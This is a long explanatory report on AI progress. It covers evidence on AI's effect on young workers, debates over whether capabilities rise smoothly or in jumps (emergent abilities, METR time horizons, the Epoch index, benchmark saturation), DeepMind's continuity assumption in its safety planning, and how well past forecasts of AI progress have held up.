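Timing partly supports them. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the junior share of hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. But remote work spread mainly in 2020 and 2021, so it less naturally explains a gap that was still widening in 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also say the gap they found persists when they control for remote work. Of the two studies, one counts young people in jobs and the other counts juniors among new hires, and Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025.

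Evidence from other countries is just as divided. In Germany, full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in the most exposed occupations fell by 14% between mid-2022 and early 2026, while total employment in those occupations grew by 1.8%. The ifo Institute, which produced the figures, says it controlled for remote work and population trends, according to ABC Color's *Los jóvenes, los primeros en notar el impacto de la IA* (2026). Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI* that in France, permanent hiring of young people fell more in exposed occupations, but so did departures. They found no significant difference in total employment at firms that used AI heavily.

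Other studies find no special effect on young workers. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that Eurofound, an EU agency, found hiring had slowed for young and older workers alike. Between 2022 and 2025, the hiring rate fell from 17.9% to 15.9% for people under 30 and from 10.2% to 8.9% for those aged 30 to 49, a slightly larger proportional drop. In Canada, youth hiring rates fell less in the jobs most open to replacement by AI, from 3.2% to 3.0%, than in jobs with low exposure, from 4.0% to 3.3%, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in American graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but weren't actively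 looking.

Young people probably face weaker hiring in occupations exposed to AI in the United States, Germany and France. It still seems possible that AI has caused anything from almost none to most of this gap. None of these studies finds a large fall in total employment.

### Is AI a normal technology?

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, base a general argument about AI on the slow spread of earlier technologies. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that economic and social effects "will be slow (on the timescale of decades)", as quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*. They compare AI to electricity, so a "normal" technology can still have large effects. They divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages: researchers improve a model, companies build products on it, users learn to work with those products, and then organisations and laws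 change. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can go, so a better model shortens only part of the process.

They also separate deployment from diffusion. A company can make a new model available to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but that is little evidence of who uses it or for what. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan reports that people used generative AI in 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

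Some of this evidence is out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that ChatGPT's growth had slowed sharply after its first 100 million users, but it had 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026. They also report that use of the thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Before that, users had to select these models from a menu, a barrier that OpenAI removed with an update.

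Critics think the comparison with electricity fails in some respects. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay posted on a discussion forum, accepts that reliability and institutions slow adoption but objects that the argument understates AI's impact. A more specific objection is that factories had to wait for wiring, motors and new buildings, while people can use a general assistant on phones they already own. Unlike a motor, an agent might also help reorganize the firm that adopts it, by rewriting old software, moving records and training staff. If so, better models would shorten the later stages as well.

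The dates for each field support the first half of this reply. Translation, search, ChatGPT and AI coding all spread within a few years. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that by the end of 2024 programmers were writing about a third of new software functions in the United States with AI, two and a half years after the first popular coding assistant came out. Medical scans and driving fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account better. The difference may be in who has to agree to the change. Google could change its results page without asking publishers, and clients could switch to machine translation without asking translators, so those who stood to lose had no say in the decision. A hospital or a robotaxi company needs permission from regulators and bears much of the liability itself.

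There is less evidence that AI can do its own integration. OpenAI still sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit its models into their work, which suggests that the models can't yet do this alone. Evidence from the software company that He and colleagues studied is mixed. When human reviewers became the bottleneck, software took over much of their work within months. But AI raised output by 44% in code projects started since 2022 and by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Integration is hardest in old, tangled systems, so if agents are learning to do it, that gap should narrow as models improve. The newer projects also use more modern programming languages, which may explain some of the difference.

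## Do capabilities rise smoothly or in jumps?

Slow adoption gives people time to adjust once a capability exists, but whether they can anticipate it depends on how smoothly AI improves. Large jumps are uncommon in the history of technology. Scores on single AI tests often rise sharply within months, while broad measures have risen fairly smoothly, though the rise became steeper in 2024.

### Ten jumps in 38 trends

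AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends, from the height of buildings to the power of explosives. Twelve trends had at least one large, robust jump, meaning a clear departure from the old trend equal to at least a century of progress at the earlier rate. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events that produced all of these jumps.

| Event | What jumped | Years early |
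|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, a giant steamship, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, a German cannon, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
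| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a military load across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

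A third of the trends therefore had a large, robust jump. The researchers found these trends by collecting suggestions of inventions that seemed to have changed everything, then looking for measures on which the change might show. A random sample would probably contain fewer jumps, so a third is a loose upper limit for similar trends. However, patchy records could have hidden some jumps, which would make the true share higher.

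Even in this sample, the average trend had only about a one in a thousand chance of a large, robust jump in any given year, but these jumps accounted for about 14% of its total progress.

Several famous inventions produced no jump. Penicillin did not put the fall in American syphilis deaths ten years ahead of trend, partly because the earlier treatment already worked. The ratings of the best chess programs never jumped more than ten years ahead of trend between 1984 and 2018. Grace found the chess curve so smooth that a point in 2008, four years ahead of trend, stood out. But the sample included only two AI trends, chess and AlexNet, and both are narrow.

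### Why the choice of measure matters

The first transatlantic cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words. A ship took more than a week, so for short messages the cable was an advance equal to two thousand years of earlier progress. At the same speed, a 1,400-word message would have taken nine and a half days, about as long as by ship, so the cable was no improvement for long letters.

Whether nuclear weapons count as a jump also depends on the measure. They were thousands of times more powerful than the same weight of older explosives, but it isn't clear that they gave more explosive power for the money. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size if ships were growing exponentially or by a constant amount each year. However, the earlier growth of British warships fits a steeper curve, and on that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early.

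AI Impacts sorted its measures by how closely they tracked what a technology was for. Trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, counting the smaller and less certain ones. The six trends in how well a product did its main job averaged 0.3, and none had a large one. This may be because engineers can push one feature very far by giving up others. For example, the Paris Gun could fire a shell 25 miles into the air, but the shell was small and the gun was only accurate enough to hit a target the size of a city. A single AI benchmark is probably more like a feature, and an average over many tasks is more like overall performance.

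Some jumps happen because a technology improves unnoticed until it becomes good enough for a particular task. The Wright brothers' plane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909, so if it could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Planes got faster for 16 years without affecting the Atlantic record because none could fly 1,600 miles non-stop. The first plane that could flew about four times as fast as the best liner. Waymo's cars similarly became more reliable for years before the company could remove the driver.

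A jump of this kind can be predictable. Grace points out that a ballistic missile, which coasts for most of its flight, must travel extremely fast to cross an ocean at all. Anyone following rocket speeds in the 1950s could have expected the speed record for crossing the Atlantic to jump as soon as a rocket could fly that far.

A jump can also be the start of a faster trend. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.4 degrees a year, and after ceramic materials arrived, it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls this link between discontinuities and changes in rate a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress, as happened in image recognition after 2012.

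### Three-digit addition

Developers can predict fairly well how a language model's average error in predicting text will fall as they increase its size, training data and computing power. Individual skills are harder to predict. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of adding three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1% of the sums right. The version with 13 billion weights got 8% right, and the version with 175 billion got 80%. The paper compares this to the weather, where a single day is much less predictable than the average for a season.

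Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined an ability as emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". By their definition, nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the results of smaller models. They listed dozens, including the ability to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on this test, and its developers suspected that the model's design was at fault. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design and 540 billion weights, later beat chance.

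Methods of using a model can be emergent too. Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved answers to mathematical word problems only in models with roughly 100 billion weights or more. Better data or training can bring an ability to smaller models, so Wei and colleagues did not claim that such thresholds are fixed. For example, training models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion weights worse and one with 68 billion better. Other researchers soon got the method to work in smaller models of a different design.

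### Does the scoring create the jump?

A sum is right only if every digit is right. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that most of the apparent jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring of this kind. If a model gets each step of a task right with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, its chance of getting all $L$ steps right is

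$$P(\text{all right}) = p^L$$

The table works this out for a task with ten steps.

| Accuracy on each step | Average number of steps right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

Accuracy on each step rises from 50% to 99%, while accuracy on complete answers rises from almost nothing to 90%. A model that gets half the steps right would probably get no complete answers right on a 100-question test.

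The GPT-3 results look much less dramatic when worked backwards in this way. If each answer is treated as three independent digits, a score of 1% corresponds to 22% accuracy per digit, 8% to 43%, and 80% to 93%. Accuracy per digit rises by about 19 points per doubling in size between 6 and 13 billion weights, and by about 13 points per doubling between 13 and 175 billion, so the apparent leap to 80% becomes a slight slowdown. This check is rough, because many of the answers have four digits and one carrying error can make more than one digit wrong.

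Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by having models from the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they scored the same answers by counting wrong characters instead of wrong answers, the jump became a smooth rise. They also gave the models many more problems and found that, even with all-or-nothing scoring, the small models did slightly better than chance, which the original tests had been too short to detect.

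They then looked at claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of these claimed abilities appeared under one of two scoring rules. One rule requires the output to match the correct text exactly, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model rates the correct option as the most likely. With two options, a model that raises its probability for the correct answer from 30% to 49% gains nothing under the second rule, but a further rise to 51% earns full credit. They also created jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

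This is strong evidence that many published jumps were not sudden changes inside the models, but weaker evidence that people could have predicted them. Wei and colleagues had already noticed small models assigning higher probability to the right answers while their scores stayed flat, but they could not tell from this at what size the scores would rise sharply. A smooth measure that researchers choose after seeing the jump is of limited use for forecasting.

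Users tend to care whether a whole task is done correctly, as with expense claims, so a model can become useful rather suddenly even when the underlying skill improves smoothly.

### When luck decides whether a model learns

Scoring doesn't explain every jump. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses research in which models gained some abilities only after their average error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even under smooth scoring. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt, simultaneous changes in several smooth measures of a small model's text, including word length and vocabulary.

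In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation compatible with both views. Researchers usually train one model of each size. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, starting each model from different random weights. They then tested the models on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups. Some had learned a method that worked on longer numbers, while others failed almost completely.

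As the models got bigger, the share that succeeded rose gradually. Suppose the share is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four sizes (these figures are invented). A laboratory that trains one model of each size might well get two failures followed by two successes. Its chart would show a sudden jump between the second and third sizes, even though the chance of success had only risen from 40% to 60%.

The two groups remained when the researchers used a smooth score, so in these experiments each model had either learned the skill or not. There was also a real threshold in the number of layers. Models with only one layer never learned to add longer numbers, and the successful group appeared abruptly once models had enough layers. But that group appeared at a smaller size than the one at which most models succeeded, so a chart with one model per size could show the threshold at the wrong size.

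The team found the same pattern in a language model with 500 million weights. They reset part of the model and retrained it 80 times on text mixed with multiple-choice questions. Some of the resulting copies learned to answer in the required format, and others did not. Nearly all copies of a model with 1.5 billion weights learned it. Nobody has shown that this happens in the largest models, because training one even twice would be extremely expensive. If it does, developers can't be sure which skills a new model will have, even if they know the exact odds.

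*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that a claimed jump is more convincing if it persists across different scoring rules, prompts and mixes of easy and hard questions, and if researchers can identify what changed inside the model. Few published cases have passed all these checks.

### Time horizons

Broad measures reduce the influence of any one skill. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures them by the length of task they can complete. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure. People with relevant expertise do each task while METR records how long they take. Each model then tries each task about eight times. METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

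$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, $h$, is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. If $h$ is one hour and $\beta$ is 1, the model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The horizon is about the difficulty of the work, since the model itself may need only minutes.

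| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's January 2026 table. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

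In 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Newer measurements support the faster rate. Using a new set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are closer to four months. The new tasks probably don't explain the faster growth, because most horizons re-estimated with them stayed within the old margins of error.

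If horizons had doubled every seven months from GPT-4's level, they would have reached about two hours by March 2026. Mythos Preview's horizon was at least eight times as long. By AI Impacts' measure, it came at least 20 months early, or three doublings at the old rate. That is a substantial change for anyone making plans, but far less than the ten years AI Impacts counts as a moderate discontinuity. The lead also built up over several models, so it looks like a faster trend rather than a single jump.

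METR is running out of tasks long enough to test the most capable models. It estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time, which requires enough tasks that the model often fails. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. Once a model completes most of the longest ones, the estimate depends on a handful of results and on the assumed shape of the curve. A real jump in 2026 could therefore be hard to distinguish from continued fast growth.

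The tasks are also limited to software and research, as METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges. A 16-hour horizon in programming is weak evidence that an agent will get a day of office work right, as the failed expense claims in OSWorld 2.0 illustrate.

### The Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates an ability for every model and a difficulty for every benchmark, choosing the values that best explain all the scores together:

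$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

Here $C$ is the model's ability, $D$ the benchmark's difficulty, and $a$ how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. Two models' ratings can be compared even if the models were never run on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link the benchmarks. Epoch can add harder benchmarks when the old ones become too easy, so the index doesn't have a fixed ceiling of 100%.

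The top score rose from 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4) to 142.3 in December 2024 (o1), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the top score grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The speed-up roughly coincides with the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. A later Epoch estimate, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year.

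At 14 or 15 points a year, the leading model should have scored about 165 or 166 when GPT-6 Astra came out. Astra scored one or two points higher, a level the trend would have reached three to seven weeks later. By then, progress was roughly two years ahead of where the slower pace before April 2024 would have put it. The time horizon, which uses a different method and narrower tasks, gives a similar figure, so the acceleration is probably real.

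The index's points are arbitrary units, and a steady rise in the index doesn't guarantee a steady rise in usefulness. An index that averages many fields can also stay on trend while one field improves suddenly.

### From 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months

That seems to have happened in mathematics. When Epoch launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a revised set of 43, and then the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning it can no longer separate the best models.

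The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch's revision in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems, including the easier tiers. Corrections can raise scores, since a correct solution is marked wrong when the answer key has an error, but they are unlikely to explain a rise of more than 90 points.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The test puts an agent into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best score when the test was released in March was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

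Astra also scored 99.9% that day when run with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's working notes. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. The model's weights were the same for both scores, which are 37 points apart, so some of what looks like a jump in AI capability can come from better software around an existing model.

Tests like these tend to produce steep curves even when ability grows steadily. In the formula for the index, suppose that $a(C-D)$ starts at −5 and rises by 2 every few months. The scores are then 0.7%, 5%, 27%, 73%, 95% and 99.3%. Almost all of the gain comes between the second score and the fifth. A test whose questions are all about equally hard for AI produces an especially steep curve in the middle, because models become able to answer most of them at around the same time.

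The choice of benchmarks makes the curves even steeper. A benchmark is of little use to researchers if current models already do well on it, so designers look for tasks that these models fail. Scores on new tests therefore start near zero, and designers replace the tests once scores approach 100%. On ARC-AGI-1, the first test in the ARC-AGI series, the best models had reached 98% by 2026. People also talk most about benchmarks on which scores rose quickly, and less about those like OSWorld 2.0, on which the best agents completed only about a fifth of the tasks in mid-2026.

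The gains were real. A model that solves nearly all of a set of research-level problems can do things that the models of 2025 could not, as the proofs of autumn 2026 confirm. But over almost the same months as the rise on FrontierMath, the broad index stayed within a couple of points of its trend. A forecaster who extended the index's trend would have been accurate, unlike one who extended the trend in FrontierMath scores.

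### DeepMind's bet on continuity

Google DeepMind has based part of its safety planning on the assumption that general capabilities will continue to rise fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, 2025). If they do, DeepMind can test its precautions on each generation of models and prepare for the next few, without having to be ready for a system of unlimited ability.

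The team first argues that when thousands of people try to improve something, they split the work into many smaller problems. If all the parts are necessary, a breakthrough in one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the parts can replace one another, progress is the sum of many contributions, so a big surprise in one has less effect on the total. The team cites AI Impacts' survey as evidence that jumps are rare when people put a lot of effort into improving a measure.

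The second argument comes from broad tests of language models. In one study the team cites, researchers predicted a model's average score from models trained with a tenth of the computing power, and were off by up to 20 percentage points. The computing power behind the largest models has grown about fourfold a year, so a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, and errors that large could leave room for considerable surprise over that time. Another study's predictions were much more accurate, estimating the average error on 17 tasks to within one point from models that used a twentieth of the computing power.

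Shah and colleagues searched for single tasks on which performance rose from chance to above 90% in one step. They found only a few, including GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a test designed to trip up language models. In both cases, the larger model had about ten times the computing power of the one before it. Progress on ARC-AGI-3 has since come close to the limit of what the team considers manageable, although like-for-like scores rose to 62.7% in two large steps.

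DeepMind can tolerate some surprises, provided they are not too large, too frequent or too general. A sudden gain in one skill matters less if a dangerous task also needs several other skills that haven't improved. This argument is reasonable for long, complicated plans, but less so for tasks such as mathematics, where a single skill is nearly the whole task.

The team lists several ways it could be wrong. A completely new approach to AI could progress at its own rate. Someone outside the company could find a better way to use a model already public, giving millions of users abilities nobody had tested. Smooth scores may be the wrong measure, since what people can do with a model often depends on all-or-nothing scores. The team takes threshold effects most seriously, such as a level of coherent reasoning that makes many new tasks possible at once. It expects their impact to be small because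 other technologies also have thresholds, yet large jumps are rare.

Most importantly, the assumption is that capabilities rise smoothly with inputs such as research effort, not necessarily over time. If AI systems took over much of AI research, research effort could multiply within months. Capabilities might then rise sharply in those months while still rising smoothly relative to effort. Shah and colleagues consider this plausible, and expect that safety researchers would need AI to do much of their work to keep up.

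## How well have past forecasts of AI progress done?

A smooth trend helps planners only if they can forecast where it leads. Researchers have published forecasts about AI for more than fifty years, and many can now be checked because their dates have passed. In surveys, researchers have often underestimated how fast AI test scores would rise, especially in mathematics. The best-known forecasts about real-world use, such as Hinton's about radiologists and the promises about robotaxis, gave dates that were far too early. The contrast is less clear when the same people forecast both test scores and real-world use.

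### How to score a forecast

Nobody can score the claim that AI will "soon transform medicine", because it has no date and no test. A forecaster has to name an outcome that strangers could agree on, a date and a probability, such as a 60% chance that some agent scores above 70% on OSWorld by the end of 2025. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared errors:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

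Here $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey of 421 people, most of them early in their AI careers. Some questions were about OpenAI's official ratings of the risks from its own models. The median forecast was a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance that the autonomy rating would do the same, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. All three changes happened. The squared errors are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would have scored.

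Three questions are far too few to judge a forecaster. With a longer record, we can check whether the forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. For forecasts of a number, people can give a range they are 90% sure of, and the result should fall inside it nine times out of ten. A single surprise is weak evidence of bad calibration, since unlikely things happen.

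### What researchers expected in 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. They estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, and at least 24 of them answered each question. The table lists nine of these milestones, plus truck driving, which came from a separate question about occupations. The survey had no designated judge of outcomes, so some of the verdicts are arguable.

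| Milestone | 50% chance by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Nearly: Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019, but not in that tournament |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Missed |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time | 2022 | Nearly: AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019 |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 2024 | Probably met at about that time |
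| Translate as well as a fluent amateur in most popular languages | 2024 | Probably met at about that time |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | Met in 2020, on the 57 games researchers normally use |
| Write a school history essay that earns high marks | 2026 | Met by about 2023 |
| Drive a truck better and more cheaply than a person | 2027 | Not yet due; driverless trucks work a few American routes |
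| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | Met in 2025, on a past paper |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems, and choose which to prove | 2059 | Partly met in 2026 |

The forecasts for games and language were accurate or a few years too late. The laundry forecast was too early, and the mathematics forecasts were decades too late. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam paper, on which the best student scored 90. The 2059 milestone has been only partly met, because the survey's definition requires a system that also decides what to prove, and OpenAI chose the problems for its October release.

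The researchers were wrong about the order as well as the speed. They expected a robot to fold laundry 28 years before a program could match the best entrants in the Putnam math competition.

Forecasters with more recent experience still misjudged progress in mathematics. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) surveyed 2,778 researchers. They expected AI to need another 27 years to solve a problem like those on the Clay Institute's prize list, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, but it took three years.

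### When might machines do everything better?

The same surveys include a question about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are meant to consider feasibility, not adoption. The researchers fit a curve to each person's probabilities, average the curves, and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. Other respondents get a similar question about when machines could do every occupation.

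| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2022 and 2023 figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) and its later journal version. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the newest round, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

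The forecast date for machines being able to do every occupation is always more than half a century later than the date for every task, and AI Impacts can't fully explain why. An occupation is presumably a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Perhaps people think of tests when asked about tasks, and of surgeons and priests when asked about occupations. A headline that gives only one of the two dates leaves out most of the uncertainty.

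Smaller changes in wording matter too. In a 2016 survey, some respondents gave the year by which they thought high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of arriving, while others gave the chance that it would arrive by a fixed year. The first method produced waits about 30% shorter. Respondents' backgrounds made an even larger difference. Those who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who took theirs in North America expected it in 74.

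The direction of the changes is more informative than any of the dates. A good forecast shouldn't drift predictably, because anyone who expects to move it earlier next year should move it earlier now. This forecast moved earlier in all three later rounds. Time alone should have moved it slightly later, because each year without the event rules out the earliest dates. Researchers seem to keep underreacting to progress, although three changes are a short record and the respondents differed from round to round.

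People's forecasts for particular AI skills can change differently from their forecasts for AI as a whole. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that included people who had also answered in 2016. They brought several near-term milestones forward but moved their date for high-level machine intelligence from 2062 to 2076, a change that could be due to chance.

The people who answer may also be unrepresentative. Only 10% replied in the latest round, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, refused to take part in the 2023 survey. He is quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* as saying that many of its questions assumed the viewpoint of people who fear extinction. That objection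 applies more to the questions about risk than to the ones about dates. In 2016, when 21% replied, Grace and colleagues found only small differences between respondents and non-respondents in seniority, citations and country.

Experts have sometimes made cautious forecasts about AI. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), when Donald Michie polled a lecture audience in London in 1972, most people thought human-level machines were at least 50 years away. They were right, since no such machines existed by 2022.

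### Forecasts of test scores

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid forecasters to predict scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of problems from school competitions on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. They had expected about 52% in 2025, so progress was nearly three years ahead of their forecast. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%.

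Both results were outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The forecasts for the other two benchmarks, video recognition and resistance to deliberately misleading images, were close, though the second forecast was slightly too high. The size of the MATH error was partly luck, because Google published the best result on the last day. With a deadline one day earlier, the forecasts would have looked much better.

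The Forecasting Research Institute found similar errors. In its 2022 tournament, AI specialists gave an 8.6% chance that a program would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. "Superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects, gave 2.3%. Models from two companies reached the gold-medal score in July 2025. The median expert on the institute's current panel expected the best score on one difficult coding benchmark in 2026 to be 14%, but a model has since scored 33%.

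The forecasters in Epoch AI's sample did better. One of the benchmarks they forecast was RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems on which a score of 1 means matching a human expert. SWE-bench Verified tests whether an AI system can fix real software faults, and Cybench tests whether it can break into computer systems.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
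|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |

The forecasters were volunteers who followed AI closely, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. That half predicted benchmark scores no more accurately than those who expected it later. Someone can predict next year's scores well and still be badly wrong about what those scores will lead to.

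### AI 2027, graded by the people who wrote it

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and then surpass people at almost everything during 2027. It included enough numbers for the group to check its accuracy later. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of real time covered roughly eight months of the scenario.

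That figure depends on the averaging method. The group averaged across categories, such as benchmarks and revenue. The 15 separate predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, largely because seven of them were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues predicted in AI 2027 that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. AI 2027 also correctly predicted that agents that use a computer would struggle to find many users in 2025.

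They judged most of their verbal predictions to be on pace as well. Some were so loose that they could hardly fail, such as that many companies would find ways to fit agents into their work. The problem with the grade for how much AI speeds up AI research is that it was low mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of the starting level, as one of its members explained in a reply at Second Thoughts.

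The group's dates have since moved in both directions. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at almost twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland then moved his median for an AI that can do all of AI research from about 2030 to 2027.

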